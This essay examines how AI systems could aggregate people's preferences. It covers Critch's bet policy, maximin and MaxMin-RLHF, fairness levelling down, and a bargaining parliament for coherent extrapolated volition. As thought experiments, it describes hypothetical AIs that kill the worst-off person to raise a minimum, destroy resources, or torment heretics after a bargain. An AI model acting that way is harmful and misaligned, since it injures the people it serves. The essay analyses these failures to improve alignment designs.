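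In experiments on a small grid, the algorithm behaved as the theorem predicts, but no human owners took part. In the peer reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), where the paper appeared, one reviewer doubted that people would agree to such a policy. The reviewer thought that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto optimal one that is unfair to them, and that they may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough.

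### Spurious unanimity

Ann and Ben both want the robot to bet on the colour of the cake, but only because they disagree about what the colour is. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), he imagines a poor country where everyone wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope that an influx of foreign goods and people will end the old way of life. The rest expect a little extra convenience and want the old way of life to survive. If they agreed about the bridge's effects, they would disagree about building it. Mongin argues that a planner should consider people's reasons as well as their preferences, and here the reasons contradict each other, so the agreement does not oblige the planner to build the bridge.

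Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each has a utility of 1 if he wins, 0 if there is no duel and −5 if he loses and dies. Fighting is worthwhile for a man only if his chance of winning is above about 83%, and each believes his own chance is at least 85%. They can't both be right, and if they are evenly matched, the duel gives each an expected utility of −2.

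The cake example has the same problem. Cutting the cake in half produces a total utility of 40, while the bet produces 30 whether the cake is red or green. Both owners prefer the bet, even though it is certain to lower the total if their utilities are comparable.

Mongin also discusses a theorem that a planner with a single set of probabilities and a single utility function can't respect every unanimous preference of people who differ in both beliefs and utilities, except in some cases by copying one person's beliefs or one person's utilities. Critch's AI avoids this result because it pairs each owner's utility function with that owner's beliefs.

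Gilboa and colleagues weaken the unanimity requirement instead. Their planner must be indifferent between two options when everyone else is, but only if people agree on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. They prove that this holds exactly when the planner combines people's utilities in one weighted sum and their probabilities in another. With equal weights, such an AI would cut the cake in half. After ten heads, it would be 97% confident in Ann's view of the coin but would still give her utility the same weight as Ben's.

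Averaging beliefs can go wrong when people have private information. In an example from Mongin, an urn contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, say 10%. Ann and Ben each draw a ball, see that it is white, and put it back without telling the other. Each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's ball was white, and so a 10% chance that the number of white balls drawn is even. The average of their probabilities is also 10%, but the number is two, so it is certainly even. If they told each other what they had drawn, they would both know this.

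Economists are still looking for a version of the Pareto principle that works when people's beliefs differ. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example that could arise when people set the rules for a shared AI. Supporters and opponents of a proposal both back a two-thirds voting rule, because each camp believes that more than two thirds of voters agree with it. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility theorem, which shows that it is hard to respect unanimity without ignoring some people, even for planners whose preferences can accommodate several beliefs at once. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious agreement can arise even when people accept the same set of possible probabilities, and proposes a weaker principle for people who share tastes.

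*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a related result for competing tendencies inside one neural network. It treats each tendency as an agent with its own probabilities for outcomes. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome. If a combined agent averages these probabilities, it can't benefit one member without harming another. If it multiplies them (with suitable exponents) and rescales the result, every member can gain, but only when there are at least three possible outcomes.

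### Consent and its limits

One can accept that spurious agreement doesn't bind a planner and still think that Ann and Ben should be free to bet. Gilboa and colleagues say only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) points out that people with the same information may still hold different beliefs. If Ann and Ben have shared all their evidence and still disagree, an AI that averages their beliefs acts on probabilities that neither accepts.

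The bet may also persuade them to cooperate. If each could get a utility of 22 by buying a separate robot, they would share a robot that made the bet but not one that cut the cake in half.

Critch doesn't recommend the policy, however. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Critch described a trade-off between cooperation and fairness, and worried that people might agree to a system that looked excellent to all of them and then badly harmed those with false beliefs. Filan replied that stock markets also reward people who know more, and seem stable. Critch answered that markets can concentrate wealth among those who can afford to make the best predictions, and mentioned the Occupy Wall Street protests. Critch hoped that owners would share information before agreeing on a policy, so that they would start on more equal terms.

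Consent justifies a bet over a cake better than it justifies a bet over an AI that two nations will depend on indefinitely. The losing nation's citizens may never have agreed to the bet, and those born later could not have agreed to it.

### Limiting the stakes

Owners can keep some of the advantages of betting while limiting their losses if the AI must give each of them a minimum amount. In the linear version of the coin example, this minimum could be 20 of the 100 units. Setting a minimum weight instead is not enough if utilities are linear, because an owner with 10% of the weight still gets nothing.

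| Arrangement | Ann expects | Ben expects | Least either can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Bet with a floor of 20 | 59 | 70 | 20 |
| Bet without a floor | 65 | 83 | 0 |

The floor lowers what Ann expects to get by 6 units and what Ben expects to get by 13, so the arrangement is no longer Pareto optimal in Critch's sense. Both still expect more than they would get from an equal split, and the loser has less reason to abandon the agreement.

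Owners could also bet money on their disagreements and keep the AI's priorities fixed. Critch and Russell give the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, though neither would base any important decision on the answer. Under the theorem, a shared AI might settle such a disagreement by giving the winner more influence over everything it does afterwards. If the weight the AI gave each owner were fixed and they bet money instead, the bet would cost the loser $100.

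## Maximizing the welfare of the worst-off

An AI that maximizes the sum of utilities may leave someone with nothing. A maximin AI avoids this whenever it can, because it ranks outcomes only by the utility of the worst-off person. But this also means it ignores everyone else's utility.

### Rawls's argument and its limits

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, talents or aims. He argued that they would choose cautiously because they have no basis for estimating how likely they are to end up in any position, they care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and other principles could have results they couldn't accept. Harsanyi had used a similar device to argue that someone with an equal chance of being anyone would maximize average utility. The argument for maximin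 therefore depends on refusing to assign such probabilities.

Rawls applied the principle to a society's basic institutions, such as its constitution and its system of property. Even there, equal liberties and fair equality of opportunity took priority over it. In a 1974 article he wrote that he did not intend maximin for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

Rawls also anticipated the objection that a penny for the poorest could outweigh a billion dollars for others. He replied that the difference principle is not meant for such abstract possibilities, since the prospects of different groups tend to rise together in a just society. But an AI that searches all feasible outcomes may well find cases where they do not rise together.

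### Sacrifice, waste and removal

Suppose one person has a utility of 1 and a thousand others have 10 each. The AI has a batch of resources that can raise the first person to 1.01 or all the others to 15. Under maximin, the AI helps the first person, although the others would gain 500,000 times as much in total. It would do the same if there were a billion others. If the AI has more batches and each can raise the first person's utility by another 0.01, it gives that person the first 900.

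Now suppose nothing can help this person. The minimum is 1 whatever the AI does, so maximin gives the same score to a world where the others have 15 and a world where they have 1. The AI could destroy the remaining resources without lowering its score.

Leximin removes this indifference. When the worst-off are equally badly off in two outcomes, it compares the second worst-off, and so on, so it would choose 15 for the others. Every leximin optimum is Pareto optimal, because a Pareto improvement raises at least one entry in the ordered list of utilities and lowers none. But leximin compares the second entries only when the first are exactly tied, so if the first person can reach 1.01, that person still takes priority over the thousand.

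The third failure arises if the AI takes the minimum over whoever exists. It can then raise the minimum from 1 to 10 by killing the first person, just as an AI that maximizes average utility can gain by removing people. Designers could prevent this by counting everyone alive at the start and giving death a very low utility. They would still have to decide whether to count future people. If the minimum includes them, and everyone alive has a utility of 10, the AI has a reason to prevent the birth of a child who would have 9.

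### A person whom nothing satisfies

Some people may benefit from every unit of resources they receive without ever becoming well off. Suppose someone's utility is 2 − 1/(1 + r), where r is the amount they receive, so that it starts at 1 and never reaches 2. If everyone else has a utility of 10 without any help, maximin and leximin both give this person everything the AI has to distribute, because their gains are too small to bring them up to anyone else's level. This differs from the case of a utility monster, which receives everything because its gains are so large.

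Rescaling utilities can make things worse. Bob cares about only one option, so range normalization sets his utility for every other option to 0, and each of those options has a minimum of 0. If everyone else rates his favourite at 0.01, its minimum is 0.01, so the AI chooses it. Bob therefore dictates the choice under maximin, although the same normalization prevented this when the AI added utilities.

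Rawls avoided the problem by measuring primary goods, so that someone with an ordinary share of them has no special claim, however dissatisfied they are. But as Sen objected, this measure also overlooks people who need more because of a disability.

Maximin causes a different problem if the AI applies it to gains and losses compared with doing nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) argue in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* that, with dozens of objectives, the AI would usually choose "no action", because almost every action scores badly on at least one of them. For example, an action with an independent 10% chance of harming each of 30 people has only a 4% chance of harming nobody. Maximin then works much like the veto in the Pareto rule.

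### MaxMin-RLHF

RLHF usually trains a single reward model on the choices of all annotators to predict which responses people prefer. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *MaxMin-RLHF* that one such model can't represent groups with different preferences, because it learns an average weighted by group size. They prove that its parameters differ from those that would suit a particular group by at least an amount proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. From this they derive a minimum loss for the group when developers train a language model with the single reward model (Theorem 1).

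*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which it matters both that rewards are learned separately and how they are combined. Half the population values options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair of options, so they can't identify B as the compromise. Learning a separate reward for each half and adding the two doesn't help, because the total is 1 for every option. Maximin and the Nash product both choose B.

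MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. It assigns each annotator to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, refits each model to its own annotators, and repeats. Then, at each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to raise that reward. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty discourages large departures from the original model.

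Two features of this procedure limit the harm maximin can do. The algorithm averages each group's reward before taking the minimum, so it would choose a coin toss that gives one group 10 and the other 0 (an average of 5 each) over a guaranteed 4 for both. The penalty also prevents large changes to the model that would bring the worst-off group only a tiny gain.

However, people's choices don't reveal which group is worst off, so the answer depends on how developers set the scale of each group's rewards. As with utility functions, adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves its predicted choices unchanged, but may mean that the algorithm never treats that group as the worst-off.

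Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model. In the data, 80% of the simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were positive and short. The two groups' preferences are compatible, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when helping one group seriously harms another.

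The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 72% for the first group and 42% for the second, which is worse than guessing.

The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. Each cell gives the figure for the first group, then the second. In the last row, the second group is the minority.

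| Training method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| Single reward, equal groups | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF did best for both groups in these comparisons. But its reward models appear to have been trained on data from groups of equal size, so the middle row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group's advantage is only 2 to 8 points. With 50 test prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the consistent direction across datasets is better evidence than any single difference.

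### Small and noisy groups

The method works less well when the group that needs protection is small. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The minority had to make up about 20% of the population before it did roughly as well as the majority.

In a variant of the task, the minority's average score under MaxMin-RLHF fell from 0.673 when the minority made up 20% of the population to 0.590 when it made up 1%. A model trained on the minority's true preferences scored 0.808. On mathematics problems, where the minority wanted detailed explanations and the majority wanted brief ones, the minority's score was 0.296 at 20% of the population, 0.137 at 5% and 0.239 at 1%.

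The cause is a shortage of data. The error in a group's reward model shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of judgements, so a group with a hundredth of the data may have ten times the error. The algorithm then gives priority to a group whose preferences are poorly estimated. Mukherjee and colleagues' alternative uses everyone's data to learn features that all groups share, and uses each group's own data only to estimate how much those features matter to it. When the minority's share was 1%, this raised its score to 0.687 for film reviews and 0.310 for mathematics, but the method did slightly worse than MaxMin-RLHF on mathematics once the share reached 15%.

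Identifying the worst-off group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues prove how many judgements are sufficient, and that number grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap between the worst-off group and the next one, so halving the gap may require 16 times as much data. They measure the gap by how strongly each group's preferences distinguish between responses, and show that the worst-off group's preferences distinguish least. This suggests that a group whose members answer almost at random could look worst off and dominate training, although its answers contain little information. Their main experiments don't test this, because they vary the size of the minority but not the noise in its answers.

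Noise is an even greater problem if the AI takes the minimum over individuals. Suppose a million people all have a utility of 10, and the AI's estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 5, so maximin would direct help to the person whose utility the AI underestimates most.

The result of maximin also depends on whether the AI takes the minimum across groups for each question or after averaging each group's rewards over all questions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats countries as groups and includes a version that takes the minimum for each question. Suppose a model pleases only the first group on one question and only the second on another, so that each group gets rewards of 1 and 0, or 0.5 on average. Bland answers that give both groups 0.3 on each question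 would score higher under the question-by-question rule, but would leave both groups worse off on average.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) object in *APPA* that taking the minimum discards every other group's feedback and that learning can stall once the worst-off group improves. They instead propose giving every group some weight, with more for groups that have done badly so far. For example, if two groups have past average rewards of 0.8 and 0.6, their weights are 12% and 88%. In tests on small language models, this rule improved the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging, and in most configurations it scored better overall than taking the minimum.

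### Levelling down

Strict equality can be more destructive than maximin. If Ann has a utility of 10, Ben has 5 and nothing can help Ben, an AI can make them equal by reducing Ann to 5. Maximin is indifferent to this and leximin forbids it, but a rule that only minimizes the gap between people requires it. Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that common methods for making algorithms fair also level down.

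In one hypothetical example, a program that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Its developers can make it flag more Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms. At some point, further false alarms become unacceptable. The developers could then close the remaining gap only by making the program miss more cancers in white patients, which would help nobody.

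This happens because fairness methods usually select the most accurate program that treats groups equally by some measure. Changing the least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalize the groups is to change such decisions in both, in favour of one group and against the other.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, FairLearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On census data, FairLearn improved results for the disadvantaged group and worsened them for the other group under all three fairness measures they tried. An IBM method did the same on a credit dataset. Developers could easily miss this loss, because standard reports show only the gap between groups.

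Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether helping one group requires a loss for another by replacing the requirement of equal rates with a minimum rate for each group. On the census data, this raised women's rate of favourable decisions to match men's without lowering men's. The loss under the equal-rates requirement was therefore avoidable, although avoiding it reduced overall accuracy more than requiring equal rates did.

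Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) report a more extreme result in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, where many fairness methods made image classifiers less accurate for every group, including the worst-off. These classifiers make almost no errors on their training images, so the methods have little inequality to correct there. A method can still narrow the gap on new images by making the classifier worse, since a classifier that guesses at random is equally accurate for every group.

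Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging classifiers by their accuracy for the worst-off group, which amounts to maximin. They warn that this works only with a suitable measure. If developers measure the share of true cases detected, a classifier that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score for every group.

Levelling down is occasionally useful as a temporary protest. Mittelstadt and colleagues mention Benton County, Oregon, which stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over whether same-sex couples could marry.

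### The case for maximin

Maximin protects small groups that an AI maximizing average utility would sacrifice. Suppose one policy gives 90% of people a utility of 14 and the rest 1, and another gives the same groups 10 and 5. The averages are 12.7 and 9.5, so an AI that maximizes the average chooses the first policy, while one that follows maximin chooses the second. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves more generally that if a policy takes some amount of utility from each member of a group and gives the same amount to each person outside it, the average rises whenever the group is smaller than half the population. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) reports that ordinary RLHF neglected minorities in this way in a controlled experiment.

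Maximin also requires less information than maximizing summed utility. When outcomes involve no risk, the AI needs to identify who is worst off in each one and compare those people's welfare levels, but it doesn't need to measure the size of anyone's gain or loss.

Small errors in the utility figures can also matter less under maximin than when maximizing the sum. Maximizing the sum gave Ann all 100 units when her utility was 1.01 per unit and none when it was 0.99, but maximin would give her 49.8 and 50.3 units respectively.

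### Weighted priority and floors

Developers can give the worse-off extra weight without ignoring everyone else. Rosenfeld and Xu, for example, suggest that a planner could choose higher weights for people with low incomes. If the weights are fixed, the objective is still a weighted sum, and maximizing it can lead to a corner solution. Weights that fall as a person's utility rises make an even distribution more likely.

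One family of criteria raises each person's utility to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. When p is 1, the result is average utility. As p falls, the worse-off count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the minimum utility. *Projection Optimization* (2025) shows that MaxMin-RLHF corresponds to this limit.

If the choice is between raising one person from 1 to 1.01 and raising a thousand others from 10 to 15, the thousand take priority at p = −4 and the one person does at p = −5. A million others would take priority even at p = −5. At any fixed p, enough people can outweigh the worst-off person, so the sacrifice others must make for that person is no longer unlimited.

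Smith and colleagues propose a similar compromise for gains and losses measured against doing nothing. In one version, a gain of x counts as ln(x + 1), while a loss of x counts as 1 − eˣ, a penalty that grows exponentially. A gain of about 4.6 offsets a loss of 1, but a loss of 2 requires a gain of about 594. The AI can therefore act when someone would lose a little, but almost never when someone would lose a lot. In simple simulated worlds where an agent had to complete a task without harmful side effects, an agent using this version learned faster than one using a fixed threshold.

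An AI that uses a threshold first brings everyone up to a floor and then pursues another goal, such as total utility. Mittelstadt and colleagues' minimum rates work this way, as do the welfare floors that Wojtowicz and colleagues tested. In the example with a thousand others, the AI can help them at once if the floor is 1, but if the floor is 5, it must first spend 400 batches of resources on one person.

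If the AI has fewer batches than that, or if nothing can help this person, it can't bring them up to the floor. An AI that had to get them as close as possible would use all its resources on tiny improvements, and one that could act only once everyone had reached the floor would do nothing. Developers can avoid both results by defining the floor by what people receive, such as medical care or income, instead of by how satisfied they are.

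## An AI parliament that bargains from a random dictator

Maximin and welfare floors protect minorities by limiting which outcomes an AI may choose. Another option is to give everyone a representative and let the representatives bargain over what the AI should do. A minority could win on the questions it cares about most by giving way on others. Yudkowsky considered such a parliament for coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for what a superintelligence should do if its developers can reliably give it a very complicated goal. In 2023 Cederborg pointed out that the parliament would give the most power to whoever wanted to do the most harm, and Yudkowsky agreed.

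### What people would want if they knew more

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligence act on the volition of humankind. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. For example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known. If Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody and would later be horrified by his wish, the AI would leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

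The AI would act only where people's volitions agree. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, almost everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that, but people would like different pizza toppings, so it should leave their pizzas alone. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that, unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might counter a weak, muddled one among 60%, and that blocking an action should be easier than bringing one about. By that standard, nobody could get the AI to torture everyone else, because almost everyone would strongly object.

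But the 2004 paper gives no formula for weighing preferences. The Arbital article points to a bargaining procedure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for a different problem.

### Bostrom's parliament

In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggests that someone unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament where each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who is 90% sure of egoism and gives total utilitarianism the other 10% would live mostly selfishly, but might donate some income to reducing the risk of human extinction, because the utilitarian delegates would give way on everything else in exchange.

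Under an ordinary majority vote, the egoists would have no reason to bargain. Bostrom therefore has the delegates act as if the parliament will choose by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. An option with 10% of the votes then seems to have a 10% chance of winning, so the other delegates have a reason to offer its supporters a deal. In fact, the parliament always chooses the option with the most votes, but the delegates never find this out.

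Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate the procedure with a choice of dinner. Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 care only about human welfare and prefer the pie, which Kira would enjoy most. Another 30 care about pigs but not clams, 10 care about both, and 20 represent an absolute ban on eating pork. Only 30 delegates consider the curry permissible, but nobody strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on it. Even a large majority has a reason to make concessions until no delegate plans to vote for an option the majority dreads.

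If the delegates reach no agreement, each votes for their own favourite option. From their point of view, this is the same as letting one delegate, drawn at random, decide everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the resulting utilities the random dictator point in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019). If pᵢ is the chance of drawing delegate i, and aᵢ is that delegate's favourite option, then delegate j's utility at this point is p₁uⱼ(a₁) + … + pₙuⱼ(aₙ). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt add that a party with little to gain from an agreement bargains from a stronger position.

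In the parliamentary version of CEV, each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want after extrapolation. Arbital gives the example of vegans, who could protect animals without seizing control of the AI. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly objected could prevent it.

### How a wish to harm becomes bargaining power

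Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a tiny group of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want the AI to hurt them as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that heretics deserve this, so they are not making a strategic threat. Cederborg also assumes that every delegate represents their person perfectly, so the problem does not come from a mistake in the extrapolation. The parliament votes only once, to choose which successor AI to build, because separate votes on separate questions could produce inconsistent choices.

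The fanatics' delegates can vote for the maximum punishment, and everyone believes these votes give it some chance of winning. So the heretics' delegates have to offer the fanatics something better than that lottery. Suppose the fanatics make up 1% of the population and everyone has the following utilities.

| Outcome | Each fanatic | Each heretic |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum punishment | 100 | −10,000 |
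| Lesser punishment | 10 | −50 |
| What the heretics want | 0 | 1 |

To a fanatic, the lottery is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. To a heretic, it is worth 0.99 − 100, or about −99. Both sides prefer the lesser punishment to the lottery, so all the delegates can agree to vote for it, and the AI then carries it out.

The heretics might bargain for something milder, since the fanatics should accept any outcome they value above 1. But the worse the maximum punishment is, the worse the deal the heretics will accept to avoid it. In Cederborg's example of a lesser punishment, the AI creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The heretics' delegates would agree even to this if the AI could devise something far worse.

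The bargain depends on the delegates' false belief that a lottery will decide the outcome. If they knew that the option with the most votes wins, the heretics could vote together and ignore the fanatics. Instead, the heretics accept a punishment because they think the fanatics might otherwise win the lottery.

The advantage also applies to people who would settle for something harmless. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* describes Bill, who thinks everyone else deserves to suffer but will give up his vote for this in exchange for something else. The more serious the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for in return.

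In the discussion of the 2023 post, Cederborg compared two animal rights activists. One opposes all suffering, while the other wants to punish anyone who would still eat meat after learning the facts. The two may be impossible to tell apart in a political debate, but the second has far more power in the parliament. The procedure meant to help vegans protect animals would therefore favour those who most wanted to punish people. Fanatics can also divide their opponents. In another of Cederborg's examples, half the heretics are willing to convert, and they escape punishment by voting to punish the other half.

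### Hell at −100 and heaven at +1

In a note added to the Arbital article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism that the random-dictator baseline gives "an outsized and potentially fatal amount of power to spoilants". Spoilants are agents who sincerely want to reverse other people's utility functions, or who want something else that happens to minimize them.

In Yudkowsky's example, 1% of people want to create hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. An ordinary person's utility is 1 in heaven, −100 in hell and 0 if they get nothing. If the other 99% all want heaven, the lottery is worth

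0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

to an ordinary person. Getting nothing is better than this, so the 1% can claim everything in return for not creating hell. In Yudkowsky's words, they can "steal the entire future".

The table shows how their power grows with the harm they want to do, on the assumption that an unharmed ordinary person's utility equals the share of resources that goes to what ordinary people want.

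| Utility of hell | Value of the lottery to an ordinary person | Most that the 1% can claim |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 2% |
| −10 | 0.89 | 11% |
| −50 | 0.49 | 51% |
| −100 | −0.01 | everything |
| −1,000 | −9.01 | everything, plus a punishment worth −9 |

How much of this they get depends on how the delegates divide the gains from an agreement. If the fanatics' utility is exactly the reverse of everyone else's, there are no gains to divide. Any outcome that is better for one side is worse for the other, so the only outcomes both sides can accept are those worth −0.01 to an ordinary person. Fanatics who also want other things may have to leave ordinary people a share of the gains.

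Disagreement among ordinary people strengthens the fanatics' bargaining position. If ordinary people want different things, and each gets only 0.5 on average when the lottery picks another ordinary person, the lottery is worth about −0.5 to each of them. They would accept an outcome considerably worse than nothing to avoid it.

One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that the problem would matter in practice, because true fanatics are rare and an AI could create minds whose pleasures are as intense as their pains. The table supports the second point, since the 1% can claim only 2% if hell is no worse than heaven is good. Rarity also helps, but only if there is a limit to how bad hell can be. If fanatics are a fraction p of the population, they can claim everything once hell is at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as heaven is good, which is 99 times for 1% and about a million times for one person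 in a million. Cederborg's argument relies on a superintelligence being able to devise ever worse punishments, which is plausible if utility has no lower limit but not if even the worst outcome is only moderately bad.

The same commenter guessed that nobody would still want eternal torture after enough reflection. Cederborg replied that the parliament would then favour whoever remained most determined to hurt others. That is true, but their advantage would be small if they wanted to do only minor harm.

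Yudkowsky concluded that developers should not use a random dictator as the starting point for negotiations. He added that anyone who cannot reliably notice the problem with this starting point, possibly including himself, is not smart enough to implement CEV.

### Why moral theories are safer delegates

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* points out that Bostrom's original procedure has the same weakness. If someone gave 1% probability to a theory whose best outcome is the worst possible one by every other theory's standards, its delegates could demand concessions just as the fanatics do. But it would be surprising if a person who was trying to act morally found such a theory plausible, whereas some among billions of people are certain to want to hurt others. A superintelligence could also create hell, while Kira's delegates can at worst make her order the wrong dinner.

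Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism because a theory's number of delegates depends only on its probability. A theory can't gain influence overall just by assigning enormous stakes to every decision. But Cederborg's fanatics get their power from how much everyone else dreads the option the fanatics would vote for, and the parliament encourages delegates to make concessions to remove such options.

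### Dropping the lottery

If the delegates know that the option with the most votes will win, a tiny group of fanatics loses its leverage. But the original problem returns, because a majority no longer has any reason to compromise. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* illustrates this with the Condorcet criterion, which requires a voting rule to choose any option that would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote.

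Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and would slightly prefer that the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. This option beats every alternative by 51 votes to 49, so any AI that satisfies the criterion must choose it. If each member of the majority gains 0.01 and each member of the minority loses 100, then for every 100 people the total gain is 0.51 and the total loss is 4,900. The criterion ignores these amounts because it counts only how many people prefer each option. Researcher Scott Garrabrant's version, which compares lotteries over outcomes, has the same result because the majority would choose a "lottery" that always gives it what it wants.

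In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared about persecuting 49% of the population would not risk a civil war over it, and constitutions and courts would hinder it. A superintelligence could remove both the risk and the difficulty. Extrapolation might even make such united majorities more common if many people want to have the same values as others.

The lottery does prevent this. Suppose a member of the majority gets a utility of 1.01 if the AI hurts the minority, 1 if both groups live in peace, and 0 if the minority gets everything it wants. The lottery is then worth 0.51 × 1.01, or about 0.52, which is much worse than peace. The majority's fear of what the minority might vote for protects the minority, but it also gives the fanatics their power.

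Developers could instead keep the lottery and let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements, but this restriction may leave them nothing to vote for.

### Ignoring hostile preferences about others

Cederborg proposes a different fix in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The same rule would apply to preferences about anyone else.

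In Yudkowsky's example, the 1% could then no longer vote for hell. If they took all the resources for themselves instead, the lottery would be worth 0.99 to an ordinary person, and the 1% could claim no more than 1% of the future. The rule would also stop the 51% majority, because the AI would ignore the majority's wish to hurt the others. Fanatics could not veto help for other people, because the AI could disregard objections to those people's happiness.

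But the rule is vague about which preferences express concern for someone. For example, a fanatic may sincerely believe that punishment will save Steve's soul. Cederborg argues that any common-sense reading of its terms would solve the problem in the thought experiment, and presents the rule as the basis for many possible designs.

It is also unclear which preferences are about Steve. Suppose Carla wants the AI to keep a violent neighbour away from her. If this is a preference about the neighbour, the AI may have to ignore it unless he approves. If it is a preference about Carla's own life, a fanatic could say the same about wanting to live in a world where every heretic is punished.

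The rule may also miss harm that nobody wants for its own sake. Someone who wants to cover the whole Earth with solar panels has no preference about Steve, but would leave him nowhere to live. Yudkowsky's definition of spoilants includes such people. If Steve's utility in that world is −100, they have as much leverage as people who want to create hell.

A commenter suggested two other safeguards: letting people delete all knowledge of themselves from others' minds, and never keeping anyone in an outcome without their consent. Cederborg replied that the fanatics would still want the AI to punish every heretic, whether or not they knew who the heretics were. These safeguards also wouldn't give Steve any influence over which preferences about him the AI adopts. Cederborg considers such influence necessary but not sufficient for a safe design, and accepts that it will often be unclear whether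 a proposal provides it.

Cederborg's rule applies only to people whose wishes the AI takes into account. The Arbital article considers the possibility that 90% of humanity, even after reflection, would want to own artificial people as slaves. These artificial people do not exist yet, so they have no delegates and can't withhold their approval. The article suggests letting the extrapolated volitions of the AI's builders and supporters approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI would repeat the extrapolation, leaving out any part of a person's will that would disregard others if given unchecked power. If they reject that result too, the AI would shut down.

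This would probably exclude Cederborg's fanatics as well, but it gives the project's contributors a power nobody else has. The commenter who thought fanatics were rare also warned that excluding people could make it harder to agree on a goal for the AI, and could even lead to war, but thought excluding fanatics would be safe because they are so unpopular.

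## Choosing the disagreement point for Nash bargaining

If a random dictator is a bad fallback for negotiations, an AI that uses Nash bargaining needs another one. In an ordinary sale, the buyer and the seller can walk away, so the natural fallback is what each would have without a deal. People can't walk away from a superintelligence, so its designers have to choose a fallback for them. The problem also affects AIs with only two owners. MIRI, an AI research institute, notes that Critch's theorem on shared AIs does not account for owners with different fallbacks.

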